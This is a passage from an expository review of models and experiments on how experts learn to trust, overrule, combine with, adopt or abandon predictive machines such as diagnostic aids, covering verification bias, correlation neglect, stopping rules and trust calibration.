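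Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An expert deciding alone takes the risk when H is at most 1/2, and she is wrong in 25% of cases. The machine, deciding alone with M, does no better. Now suppose the machine advises the expert, recommending the safe choice when M is above 1/2 and the risk otherwise. She then takes the risk if H is at most 1/4 when the machine recommends the safe choice, and if H is at most 3/4 when it recommends the risk. This reduces her errors to 12.5% of cases. She overrules the machine in a quarter of all cases, and three-quarters of those decisions are right.

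If the machine gave her the number M instead of a recommendation, she could add it to H and never be wrong. The gain from deciding jointly therefore depends on how much of their information she and the machine pass to each other.

A hospital could start recording the private information that the dermatologist now uses, and a later version of the machine could use it too. Her advantage is most likely to last where that information is hard to record.

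### Predicting outcomes and judging their worth

The expert may also contribute judgment, which Agrawal and colleagues define as working out what each action would be worth in a given state of the world. This takes effort, and they separate it from prediction, which estimates what the state is. In their example, a machine can estimate the probability that a card payment is fraudulent, but to decide whether to approve it, the bank also has to know how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer and how bad it would be to pay a thief.

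In their model, a safe action always yields the same payoff, while a risky one yields more or less than that, depending on the state. The decision-maker doesn't know which until she thinks about it. For example, suppose the safe action yields 1 and the risky one yields either 2 or −1. There are two equally likely states, and in each the risky action is as likely to yield 2 as −1.

Without prediction or judgment, she takes the safe action and gets 1. Prediction alone adds nothing, because even when she knows the state, she doesn't know the risky action's payoff in it. With judgment alone she gets 1.25 on average, because there is a one-in-four chance she finds that the risky action is good in both states. With both, at no cost, she gets 1.5 on average. Prediction therefore adds 0.25, but only if she also exercises judgment.

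Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgment complement each other in this way when the two states look similarly promising beforehand. When she expects very different payoffs in the two states, prediction and judgment become substitutes. If the risky action is 99% likely to be good in one state and 20% likely in the other, prediction alone adds 0.49 and judgment alone adds 0.20, but together they add only 0.60.

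The action threshold for a biopsy depends on the benefit B and the cost c, which are matters of judgment. A machine that only recommends whether to act has a threshold built in. Suppose it estimates a 12% probability of cancer and recommends a biopsy because its makers set the threshold at 10%. If the patient is frail and heals badly, the right threshold for him may be 20%. The dermatologist should then overrule the machine, even if she accepts its estimate.

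This is a reason for a person to set the threshold, but not necessarily for her to decide every case. If a hospital can record each patient's threshold in advance, the machine can apply it. Agrawal and colleagues' 2017 argument for keeping a person involved depends on their assumption that only people could work out what outcomes are worth.

### Learning how to combine

Even if the machine complements the expert, she still has to learn how to combine its prediction with her own judgment. Theorem 7 in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* addresses this problem. The machine is again one of two types, but now a joint decision is best with either type. With the first type, the expert should act only if she and the machine both flag a case, while with the second she should act if either of them does. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the first type must have higher sensitivity and lower specificity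 than the second, so we can call the first eager and the second cautious.

For example, suppose the eager machine has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, and the cautious machine has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. The expert is right in 80% of cases. The base rate is 20%, and her threshold is also 20%, which means that a needless action counts as −0.25.

| Rule | Eager machine | Cautious machine |
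|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Machine alone | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| Act only if both flag | **0.136** | 0.094 |
| Act if either flags | 0.094 | **0.136** |

Deciding jointly does better than either party alone under the right rule, and worse than both under the wrong one. In this example, if she gives the eager type a probability between 38% and 62%, she is too unsure to gain from a joint rule and does best to follow her own judgment alone.

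Her learning goes wrong only in the direction of believing that the machine is eager. Once she is fairly sure that it is, she acts only on cases that both of them flag, so the machine has flagged every case she verifies. An eager machine is more likely than a cautious one to flag any case, whether or not it needs action. Every case she verifies therefore raises the log odds that the machine is eager, by 0.46 if the flag was correct and by 2.08 if it was a false alarm.

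According to the theorem, she always recognises an eager machine. If the machine is cautious and the base rate is at or below a limit p_C, she becomes certain that it is eager. Above the limit, chance determines whether she becomes certain that it is cautious or that it is eager. In the example p_C is about 4%, so at a base rate of 20% she may correctly conclude that the machine is cautious. If she concludes that it is eager, she will wait for a second flag, which a cautious machine seldom gives, and will act in only 48% of the cases that need it.

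As in the earlier theorems, this expert ignores what she could learn from unverified cases, which is hard to believe here. At a base rate of 20%, the eager machine flags 51% of all cases and the cautious one flags 16%. She could tell them apart from how often the machine flags a case, without learning any outcomes. An eager machine flags more cases than a cautious one at every base rate, so this check always works eventually, though it takes longer when the two types are similar.

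### Counting the same evidence twice

Someone who uses advice perfectly cannot, on average, decide worse with it than without it, because she could always ignore it. For a common family of error measures, Amin and colleagues prove that the gain from a machine's advice equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for misusing it. When the penalty is larger than that value, the expert and machine together do worse than the expert alone.

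They study in detail a kind of misuse called correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Suppose 20% of the moles a dermatologist examines are cancerous, and she and a machine are each right 80% of the time, for cancerous and benign moles alike. If she flags a mole, the probability of cancer rises to 50%. If the machine flags it too and its opinion is independent, the probability rises to 80%. But if the machine relies on the same ragged edge that worried her, and would always agree with her, the probability stays at 50%.

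In their model, the expert and the machine estimate an unknown quantity. Each draws on a set of clues, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the machine's clues that the expert already has. Precision measures how much information a source carries. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the expert's information and τ_A that of the machine's. The expected squared errors are

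- 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H) for the expert alone;
- 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A) for the machine alone;
- 1 / T + 2λτ_A / T² for an expert who neglects the overlap, where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The last term is her loss from the overlap. If λ is below 1/2, even a weak machine helps the expert. If λ is above 1/2, the machine helps only once τ_A exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). Once τ_A passes a second, higher limit, the machine does better without her. The table shows which arrangement is best when τ₀ and τ_H are equal, with the machine's precision given relative to the expert's.

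| Overlap | Expert alone is best | Joint decision is best | Machine alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Up to 0.68 | From 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Up to 1 | Never | Above 1 |

With an overlap of 85%, either this expert or the machine should decide alone, however good or bad the machine is. If she allowed for the overlap, using both sources would always be at least as good as using one. So in this model, automation is better than a joint decision only because she doesn't allow for the overlap.

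Amin and colleagues suggest training machines to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. They also argue that the overlap between machine and expert stays roughly constant as the machine improves, provided it keeps drawing on the same pool of data. If so, a more accurate version of the machine may mostly reproduce the expert's judgments more precisely.

### Looking less carefully after advice

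Advice can also change how much the expert finds out for herself. A doctor who sees a reassuring score may order fewer tests, which can be rational if tests take time and effort. In *Human and machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) modelled a person who must make an effort to gather her own information. According to the summary of their result in *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026), a machine's predictions never make her decisions worse on average when there are two possible states and two actions, and a correct answer is worth the same in both states.

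Chen and colleagues extend this guarantee to every problem with two states, whatever the actions and payoffs, for a broad class of effort costs. They judge decisions by their results, without subtracting the expert's effort. She may investigate less after advice, but the information in the advice at least makes up for what she no longer finds out. The theorem covers, for example, a biopsy decision that depends only on whether a mole is cancer.

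With three states, the guarantee fails. In their example, 10% of patients are severely ill and gain 3 from treatment, 30% are mildly ill and gain 1, and the other 60% have a condition that makes treatment harmful, so they lose 3. Without advice, the doctor investigates before deciding, and her decisions are worth 0.364 per patient. Then she gets a machine that identifies every severe case without error. She treats those patients and stops investigating the rest, because looking for mild cases alone is not worth her effort. The value of her decisions falls by 17.6%, to 0.300 per patient.

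The doctor is better off, because she used to put effort worth 0.244 per patient into investigations and now puts in none. Patients with mild illness are worse off, because nobody looks for them any more. A machine that treated the severe cases without her would also achieve 0.300, so the doctor contributes nothing after the advice arrives. The expert working alone makes better decisions, but automation is better once her effort is counted.

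The loss does not come from bad advice, and slightly better advice may not remove it. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some advice causes this kind of harm, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. They recommend that anyone evaluating such a machine record follow-up tests and reviews as well as final decisions.

### When overruling carries a personal risk

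An expert may fear that a mistake will look worse if she went against the machine's recommendation. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the recommendation is a default, and an expert who wrongly departs from it suffers an extra personal loss, Δ, for example from an audit or public criticism. This loss shifts her decision threshold, even though the patient or defendant is no worse off than after any other mistake.

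Suppose a needed biopsy brings a benefit of 4 and a needless one causes a harm of 1, so that a biopsy is justified when the probability of cancer is above 20%. If the dermatologist faces a further penalty of 4 for missing a cancer against the machine's advice, her threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 4 + 4), or 11%, whenever the machine recommends a biopsy. Suppose also that she has the worse machine from the first example and knows that it is worse. When only the machine flags a mole, the probability of cancer is 13%. She should send the patient home, but because 13% is above her threshold of 11%, she orders the biopsy to protect herself.

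In 1,000 cases, this leads to 28 more needed biopsies and 192 more needless ones than she would order without the machine. If a needless biopsy counts as −0.25, the value of her decisions falls from 0.120 to 0.100 per case. The machine alone would yield 0.080, so the expert alone is best. With the better machine, the same fear would do no harm, because she would want to follow its flags anyway.

In the example with the two numbers, if departing from either recommendation brought her a very large personal loss, she would follow the machine unless she was certain. She would again be wrong in 25% of cases, as often as the machine. Her private information would then bring no benefit, and automation would give the same results without taking up her time.

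McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing what the machine recommends. If experts are too afraid to overrule one of its recommendations, the machine should generally give that recommendation less often. It could also output "don't know" in borderline cases, so that the expert knows the case is uncertain and is free to use her own information. Withholding advice loses some information, but they show in a model that it can still improve decisions overall.

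### What happens as machines improve

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, show that a better machine may not improve the joint result if the person misjudges its ability. Their model concerns finished work rather than decisions to act, but it also has a machine that goes first and a person who checks.

A worker spends a fixed time t₀ setting up each project. The machine attempts it and succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the machine's scale and α describes how well scale turns into success at this kind of task. The worker then spends a further time t checking the result, and corrects a failure with probability 1 − e^(−t). She knows s but has to guess α. If she has C hours in all, the expected number of successful projects is

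(1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C / (t + t₀).

More checking makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. If the expert knows α, she checks less as the machine improves, takes on more projects and gets more done. If she overrates α, she checks too little.

The table shows the number of successful projects per 100 hours, with a set-up time of one hour, when the worker's estimate of α is correct, twice the true value, or half the true value.

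| Machine succeeds by itself | Correct estimate | Twice the true value | Half the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 18% | 35.1 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| 30% | 38.3 | 29.5 | 37.6 |
| 50% | 50.3 | 50.3 | 45.4 |

A worker who overrates both machines gets less done with the one that succeeds 30% of the time than with the one that succeeds 18% of the time. She believes the better machine succeeds half the time, so she stops checking and completes fewer projects successfully than she would with no machine. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox and prove that it appears whenever the overestimate is large enough. A worker who underrates the machine wastes time on checking, but her results still improve with every better version.

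Overrating the machine does the most damage when its ability is intermediate. If the machine is weak, the worker has little reason to stop checking its work, and if it is strong enough, she no longer needs to check. In this example, checking stops being worth the time once the machine's success rate reaches 50%, although the worker still has to set up each project.

Qi and Wang doubt that workers will correct their estimates with experience, because machines change quickly, the same machine performs very differently from task to task, and verification bias hides some of the machine's mistakes.

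The employer has another reason to worry about workers overrating the machine, because the employer pays for each use and the worker does not. Even a worker who judges the machine correctly checks less than her employer would like, and one who overrates it checks even less. Qi and Wang consider two remedies: correcting workers' beliefs about the machine, and charging them part of its running cost. Correcting beliefs can hurt an employer whose workers underrate the machine, because their extra checking may be closer to what the employer wants.

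## What the theory says about adopting, keeping or abandoning

An organisation can learn something about a machine by watching how an expert's trust in it changes. De Véricourt and Gurkan write in the abstract of *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* that their findings suggest guidelines on whether to adopt a machine fully or reject it. Three rules follow from their Theorems 3 and 4, which describe what the expert can end up believing about each type of machine.

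### What the expert's behaviour reveals

If the machine is worse than the expert, her belief always settles eventually. She usually rejects the machine, though she may accept it when base rates are high. Only a machine that is better than the expert can keep her hesitating forever, so lasting hesitation is a reason to adopt the machine fully.

If the machine is better, the expert either hesitates for ever or becomes certain that it is better. So if she settles on rejecting it, the machine is worse and the organisation should abandon it.

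An expert's settled acceptance of the machine is harder to interpret. Up to the base rate p_W, she always ends up rejecting a worse machine, so acceptance means the machine is better. Above p_W, she can settle on accepting either a better or a worse machine.

The percentages in the table come from the earlier example, in which the expert is right in 80% of cases and the machine in either 90% or 70%.

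| Base rate | She hesitates for ever | She settles on rejection | She settles on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to p_B (33%) | Better machine: adopt | Worse machine: abandon | Does not happen |
| From p_B to p_W (33% to 65%) | Does not happen | Worse machine: abandon | Better machine: adopt |
| Above p_W (65%) | Does not happen | Worse machine: abandon | Could be either: check first |

Her acceptance above p_W is still weak evidence that the machine is better, because she always accepts a better machine but only sometimes accepts a worse one. If the two types were equally likely at the start and she had an even chance of accepting a worse machine, her acceptance would raise the probability that the machine is better from 50% to 67%.

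An observer can draw a conclusion from the expert's doubt that the expert cannot draw herself, because the observer also knows how the expert's belief would have moved with each type of machine. At a base rate of 20%, a worse machine pushes her belief down whether it is high or low, so each recovery from a low point is evidence for a better machine.

An organisation can't observe what an expert believes about the machine, only how often she overrules it. At a base rate of 20%, an expert who has rejected the worse machine overrules it every time they disagree, which is in 38% of cases. An expert who is hesitating over the better machine alternates between periods in which she never overrules it and periods in which she overrules it in 26% of cases. Fully adopting the better machine would raise her accuracy from about 85% to 90%, or 50 fewer mistakes in 1,000 cases.

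All three rules assume that if everyone knew the machine's type, it would be best for one party to decide alone. If the expert's threshold makes a joint decision best with either type of machine, her overruling the machine is not a sign of doubt.

### How long to wait

The theorems describe what happens after infinitely many cases, but an organisation sees only a finite number. At a base rate of 20% and high belief, the better machine lowers the expert's log odds, L, by an average of 0.043 per case, with a standard deviation of 0.33. After n cases, the total drift is 0.043 × n and the typical chance variation is 0.33 × √n. The drift takes about 230 cases to reach twice the chance variation.

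At low belief, the same test needs about 160 cases to detect the rise caused by a better machine and about 210 to detect the fall caused by a worse one. An organisation needs to see several such swings before it can conclude that her hesitation is lasting, so the first rule may take many hundreds of cases to apply.

A temporary loss of trust can also look like permanent rejection. If the expert's belief in the better machine is just above 50%, one false alarm lowers it to 25%. By a standard bound for random walks, the chance that it then falls below 5% before recovering is at most 16%. But such episodes recur for as long as she hesitates, so her belief will eventually fall that low. An organisation that removed the machine at that point would lose a good one.

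It would do better to keep recording the machine's recommendations while the expert decides alone. When she decides alone, the cases she verifies move her belief in the right direction at every base rate (Theorem 1). Removing the machine entirely would end this evidence when it is most reliable.

Counting agreements is faster than waiting for hesitation. In the example, the agreement rate is 74% with a better machine and 62% with a worse one, so after about 65 cases the expected agreement with the better machine is two standard deviations above that with the worse one. Like the three rules, this method assumes that mistakes are independent, and if they overlap enough, even a settled rejection can be wrong.

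### If the machine, the expert or the error rates differ

The rules also assume that the machine never changes. Suppose the expert has recorded the worse machine's recommendations for 1,000 cases at a base rate of 20%, and her log odds that it is the better machine have fallen to about −49. If a software update now turns it into the better machine, her log odds rise by only 0.037 per case, so her belief takes about 1,300 more cases to return to 50%. She was right to reject the machine before the update, but she keeps rejecting it after the reason for doing so is gone.

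An expert can also keep accepting a machine's advice after the reason for accepting it has gone. At a base rate of 70%, if a better machine that she follows deteriorates into the worse one, her belief in it keeps rising by 0.024 per case, so she will probably never notice. If versions of the machine alternate quickly, the organisation also can't tell from her hesitation which version it has today. At a base rate of 20%, she would keep hesitating if the machine were the better type in more than about 57% of cases.

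The expert's skill may also change. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that people learn to judge for themselves by checking an assistant's answers. If the assistant is always right, they have little reason to check, so they may learn less from it than from one they know makes mistakes.

If full adoption reduced the expert's accuracy from 80% to 65%, even the machine that is right in 70% of cases would be more accurate than she is, so she would be wrong to abandon it even if she knew exactly which machine she had. If she instead improved to 92%, an organisation that adopted the 90% machine because she had once hesitated over it would lose accuracy.

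Wrong assumptions about error rates can stop the expert from ever reaching a decision. Suppose she believes that the machine is right in either 90% or 70% of cases, but its true accuracy is neither. At a base rate of 20%, she hesitates forever if the true figure is between about 81% and 95%, and rejects the machine if it is lower. If she hesitates forever, the machine is still better than she is, although she would wrongly reject one that was right in 81% of cases.

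If she instead assumes that the two possible accuracies are 85% and 65%, the lower limit falls to about 76%. She could then remain undecided forever about a machine that is right in 77% of cases, and full adoption would be a mistake. The first rule is therefore only as good as the organisation's assumptions about how accurate a better and a worse machine would be.

### Two forms of mistrust

So far the expert has had no prejudice against the machine. De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider an expert who mistrusts it and either gives its predictions too little weight or overreacts to its mistakes.

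In Theorem 5, the expert calculates the probability that acting is right twice, once from her own judgment alone and once from the machine's recommendation alone. She then compares a weighted average of the two with her threshold. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* proves that, within certain limits on the weights, Theorems 3 and 4 still hold with the same values of p_B and p_W.

In the example with a base rate and a threshold of 50%, the theorem applies if the weight on her own judgment is between 40% and about 57%. At a weight of 50%, she switches to the machine once her belief in it passes 50%, but at a weight of 55% she waits until her belief reaches 83%. The higher weight makes her slower to follow a good machine but does not change what she finally learns about it.

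At a weight of 65%, she always follows her own judgment, even when she is certain the machine is better. For example, if only she flags a case, her two probabilities are 80% and 10%, and their weighted average is 55.5%, so she acts. Because she decides alone, she learns the truth about the machine, but she never uses what she learns. She keeps overruling a better machine in 26% of cases. An organisation that took this as a rejection of the machine would abandon it by mistake.

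Overreacting to mistakes affects what she learns. In Theorem 6, she multiplies the effect of each of the machine's mistakes on her log odds by a number µ, which is at least 1. When µ is 2, a single mistake cancels almost nine correct recommendations, compared with just over four when µ is 1. Three limits determine the outcome:

- µ_H is the value above which even a better machine loses her trust while she decides for herself;
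- µ_B is the value at or above which a better machine no longer gains her trust while she follows it;
- µ_W is the value at or above which a worse machine no longer gains her trust while she follows it.

In the example, µ_H is 2.06 at every base rate. The other two limits rise with the base rate, because the machine then raises fewer false alarms for each correct flag.

| Base rate | Value of µ | Better machine | Worse machine |
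|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 to 2.06 | She hesitates for ever | She rejects it |
| 20% | Above 2.06 | She rejects it | She rejects it |
| 50% | 1 to 2.06 | She recognises it | She rejects it |
| 50% | Above 2.06 | She rejects it | She rejects it |
| 70% | 1 to 1.25 | She recognises it | She may reject it or accept it |
| 70% | 1.25 to 2.06 | She recognises it | She rejects it |
| 70% | 2.06 to 4.80 | She may reject it or accept it | She rejects it |
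| 70% | Above 4.80 | She rejects it | She rejects it |

At a base rate of 70%, the expert sees too few of the worse machine's mistakes. If she overreacts moderately, giving each mistake she sees between 25% and 106% more weight than it deserves, she makes up for the ones she misses and learns correctly. The same overreaction does not help at a base rate of 20%, where she already sees too many mistakes relative to correct recommendations.

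The second rule is unreliable when the expert overreacts strongly. If µ is above 2.06, the expert may settle on rejecting the machine only because they are unforgiving. Lasting hesitation is still a sign of a better machine, because a worse machine does not cause it at any value of µ.

### Adopting before anyone knows the weak spots

These rules require a long record, but people often have to decide whether to adopt a machine before they have used it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies this decision for generative AI, whose reliability can vary sharply between tasks that look alike.

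He models tasks as points along a line. The machine has the right answers at scattered points and interpolates between them, so it is least reliable in the middle of a long gap. The user cannot see where the gaps are. On a task where the machine's expected squared error is σ², using it is worth 1 − σ²/q and doing without it is worth 0, where q is the largest such error she can tolerate. She can tolerate less error when mistakes do more harm or are harder to catch.

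If known points are scattered at random, with λ of them per unit of length, the average gap between them is 1/λ. The average gap around a random task is twice that, 2/λ, because a task is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. Gans gives the example of a bridge with spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the span under her feet averages 6.8 metres. If she can only accept an average below 6 metres, she should stay off the bridge, even though the average span is within her limit.

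Within a gap, the average squared error is one-sixth of the gap's length. The average over all tasks is therefore 1/(3λ), and a user who must rely on the machine everywhere or nowhere should adopt it only if

q ≥ 1/(3λ), which is the same as R = 3λq ≥ 1.

R is the error she can tolerate divided by the average error she will meet. A test that weighted all gaps equally, whatever their length, would put the average error at half its true value and make the machine look twice as reliable as users find it.

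If she learns where the weak spots are, she can use the machine only where its error is below q. Gans's formulas give the following average values per task:

| R | Uses the machine everywhere | Uses it only where it is reliable enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

A machine with an R of 0.5 fails the adoption test badly, but a user who knows its weak spots can still gain by using it on about 35% of tasks. This is an argument against abandoning a machine only because its average performance is poor. At an R of 2, knowing the weak spots adds little, because the machine is already good enough for most tasks.

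Gans derives an upper limit on how much uncertainty remains after t tests for a user who keeps testing the machine where she is least sure of it. After an initial period, this limit is proportional to γ/t, where γ measures how much there is to learn and grows with t. In a narrow, standardised job, γ grows slowly and she soon knows what to expect, but it grows faster when tasks vary in many ways, and she may then need far more tests. Gans calls this a speed limit, although the inequality guarantees that she will learn at least that fast.

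Few users could test a predicting machine on tasks where mistakes are dangerous. Gans shows that a user who gives the machine only tasks she considers safe can miss improvements elsewhere. A new version may be excellent at a task she stopped giving it years ago, but she doesn't benefit from the improvement until she tries that task, or one similar enough to change her mind about it.

### What a deliberate check is worth

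The expert could act on some cases just to find out whether the machine was right. This makes the decisions in those cases worse on average, but it may improve many later ones.

Suppose the base rate and the biopsy threshold are both 20%, and the expert thinks the machine is equally likely to be better or worse than she is. A needed biopsy counts as 1 and a needless one as −0.25. Her own decisions are worth 0.12 per case, and the machine's are worth 0.16 if it is better and 0.08 if it is worse. The machine's expected value is therefore 0.12 per case, the same as hers.

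After the next patient, the hospital will choose one of them for all later cases. If it verifies whether the machine is right about this patient, there are two possible results:

- The machine is right, which has a probability of 80%. The belief that it is better rises to 56%, and the hospital adopts it. The expected value of each later case is 0.125.
- The machine is wrong, which has a probability of 20%. The belief falls to 25%, and the hospital abandons it. Each later case is worth 0.12.

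The result is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.005, or 0.004, for each later case. There is a 32% chance that the expert would order a biopsy for this patient anyway, so deciding in advance to do one whatever she thinks adds only 0.68 × 0.004, or about 0.0027, per later case. Deciding in advance also lowers the expected value for this patient by 0.12, because a biopsy on a randomly chosen patient has an expected value of 0. The total gain exceeds this loss if at least 45 later cases depend on the choice. With 1,000 later cases, the gain is more than 20 times the loss.

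One patient has the needless biopsy while others benefit, and arithmetic cannot determine whether that is fair. A second expert's review or a follow-up appointment may provide similar evidence with less burden on the patient.

A check has no value if it cannot change the decision. *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (2025) makes this point about a firm that means to replace its machine whatever the test result. If the hospital in the example put the probability that it had the better machine at only 10%, one correct recommendation would raise that to 12.5%, and the hospital would still abandon the machine. It would need nine correct recommendations in a row to change its mind. A series of checks can therefore be worthwhile even if the first check alone has no value.

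Taking the future into account makes the expert more willing to learn, but does not guarantee that she will find the truth. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) studies a person who can learn about a risk only by taking it, and who weighs later benefits as well as immediate ones. If the bad outcome is rare enough that the risk is worth taking, she either keeps taking it forever and learns how rare the outcome is, or stops at some point, overestimating how likely it is. An expert who could learn about her machine only by following it could give it up in the same way after it made a few early mistakes, even if each of her decisions was reasonable.

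### When to stop testing

A stopping rule determines when to end a test and choose. The general principle in *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) is to keep collecting evidence exactly as long as its expected value exceeds its cost. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) applies this principle to a doctor who can treat a patient now or order another test.

The rule can be simple when there are only two possibilities. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) describes a test that assigns a loss to each observation, to wrongly adopting something new and to wrongly rejecting it. The best rule sets two limits on the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one possibility than under the other. For the expert, the logarithm of the Bayes factor is how far L has moved since she started. The organisation adopts the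 machine if L reaches the upper limit, abandons it if L reaches the lower one, and otherwise continues the test. The limits only work if L includes all the evidence. An expert who leaves out unverified cases could reach the wrong limit because of verification bias.

The organisation can also fix the length of the test in advance. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, consider a firm that tries two options on randomly chosen customers and then gives everyone else the one that did better. A longer test makes the final choice more reliable, but it gives more customers the inferior option and leaves fewer to benefit from the choice. If N is the total number of customers, the best number to test on each option is

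n = √(N × h / 4 + (3h / 4)²) − 3h / 4.

Here h is the variance of results between customers divided by the variance of the firm's prior for each option's average. The formula assumes that the results and the prior both follow normal distributions and that neither option looks better beforehand.

A hospital could compare the expert alone with the machine alone in this way. In the biopsy example, the value of each expert decision has a variance of about 0.156. If the hospital expects the two to differ by about 0.04 per case, h is about 195.

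| Total cases | Cases in the test | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 240 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 1,130 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 4,130 | 4% |

The test size grows roughly with the square root of N, the total number of patients, so a large hospital network should test on more patients than a small clinic, but on a smaller share of them. A conventional significance test with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.04 would need about 3,050 cases regardless of N, so the small clinic could never complete it.

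Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, give a limit on testing that applies even if a hospital doesn't know enough to estimate h. They show that, for two options and approximately normal averages, testing on a third of its cases is better than testing on more, whatever the true difference between the options. This limit does not carry over to a comparison of the expert alone, the machine alone and the two together. With three options whose results vary by even slightly different amounts, they find that no length of test can be ruled out in this way.

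Feit and Berman assume that putting the winner into use costs nothing. Real organisations pay for licences, training and new procedures when they adopt a machine, and again when they remove it. Let K be the cost of switching and M the number of cases left after the test. In the example, the machine's expected advantage over the expert is 0.08 × (b − 0.5) per case, where b is the belief that it is better. A hospital without the machine should adopt it only if

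b > 0.5 + K / (0.08 × M),

and a hospital that already uses it should abandon it only if

b < 0.5 − K / (0.08 × M).

Suppose switching costs as much as 20 needed biopsies are worth. With 1,000 cases left, a hospital should adopt the machine if b is above 75% and abandon it if b is below 25%. In between, it should keep its current arrangement, so two hospitals with the same evidence may both be right even if only one uses the machine. With 10,000 cases left, this middle range shrinks to between 47.5% and 52.5%. With 500 or fewer, no evidence would justify a switch. M, the number of cases left, should include only those before the next major update, since the hospital may then have to test the machine again.

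## Controlled experiments: how well people learn and overrule

In an experiment, researchers can know the right answer to every case, including those a hospital would never verify. They can therefore check whether people learn how good a machine is and whether they improve on its decisions by overruling it. On the whole, participants learn fairly well when they see the right answers, but they are much worse at overruling the machine.

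### Learning from complete feedback

Li and Steyvers (2026, *Learning to Trust*) asked each of 200 people in an online experiment to judge 50 times whether a machine was right. Each time, participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour the machine had picked as the most numerous and the confidence it stated. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. After each judgment, participants learned whether they had been right.

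The machine was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment, but its stated confidence meant something different in each. In the reversed version, for example, high confidence meant the machine was probably wrong. Someone who knew exactly what the confidence meant could have judged 97% of cases correctly.

| Stated confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 cases | Correct judgments, last 10 cases |
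|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with the equation

log(v / (1 − v)) = t + w × log(c / (1 − c)),

where c is the machine's stated confidence and v is how likely the participant thinks it is to be right. The number t measures her general trust in the machine, and w measures how much attention she pays to its stated confidence. After each answer, both numbers shift in proportion to the gap between what she expected and what happened.

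At the start, participants typically expected the machine to be right about 65% of the time when it stated 50% confidence. By the end, the fitted figure was about 13% for the overconfident machine and 92% for the underconfident one. But with the reversed machine, 44% of participants were still right in at most 60% of the last 20 cases, compared with under 15% of participants in each of the other versions. Their w had fallen to about zero, which means they had stopped using the stated confidence but had not learned to interpret it in reverse.

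In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who saw the right answer after each question also learned within a few rounds to match their reliance on a language model to its accuracy. The results suggested that they might miss subtler clues, such as advice that contradicts itself, which are all a user has when nobody reveals the answer.

People's stated beliefs about a machine change less smoothly. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used a machine for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, ten times per task. Each time, participants chose whether to use the machine's answer, learned whether it was right, and reported how likely they thought it was to be right in future. The reported belief did not change in 67.3% of the 7,200 cases.

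Biswas and colleagues compared these reports with a Bayesian benchmark. Suppose someone starts with a belief p₀, held as firmly as if it came from S earlier cases. After s correct answers and f mistakes, it should be

(S × p₀ + s) / (S + s + f).

If she starts at 70% and S is 10, a single mistake should lower her belief to about 64%. On average, participants changed their reported beliefs by about half the benchmark amount. Among the reports that changed at all, the change was about 95% of the benchmark. The average was therefore low largely because some reports didn't change. Participants who reported no change may still have changed their minds slightly, since people tend to round their answers.

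Some participants never changed their report within any of the three tasks. Their beliefs about the machine's accuracy were wrong by 29.5 percentage points on average, both at the start and at the end. Among the others, the average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1, although both groups saw equally surprising results.

In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, an expert who missed some updates at random would simply learn more slowly. Missing more of the machine's successes than its mistakes would be worse. In the earlier example, if she registered mistakes more than about twice as often as correct recommendations, she would eventually reject even a better machine, like the expert who overreacts to mistakes. Biswas and colleagues found that reports were more likely to change after surprising results and, allowing for surprise, slightly more likely to change after mistakes, but the effect of mistakes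 was far too small to cause a rejection by itself.

### Seeing outcomes only after acting

The theory describes people who supervise a machine and see outcomes only when they act. No experiment appears to have put people in this situation, but psychologists and economists have studied the same kind of feedback without a machine.

*Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) argued that people who get no feedback on their negative decisions assume those decisions were right. For instance, a manager who turns down an applicant remembers the applicant as unsuitable. In *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté* (Esponda and Vespa, 2015), participants' own choices gave them valuable but biased information. Anyone who understood the bias could easily have corrected for it, but essentially no participant did so fully.

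De Véricourt and Gurkan assume a somewhat different mistake. Their expert ignores unverified cases, whereas Elwin and colleagues' participants seem to fill in the missing outcomes. Which mistake an expert makes would greatly affect what she learns about her machine.

In the earlier example, the expert is right in 80% of cases, a better machine in 90% and a worse one in 70%. Suppose that whenever she does not act, she assumes the case needed no action. She then counts the machine as right if it also left the case alone and wrong if it flagged the case. The table shows the resulting drift in her log odds that the machine is better.

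| Base rate | Machine | Drift when b is below 50% | Drift when b is above 50% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
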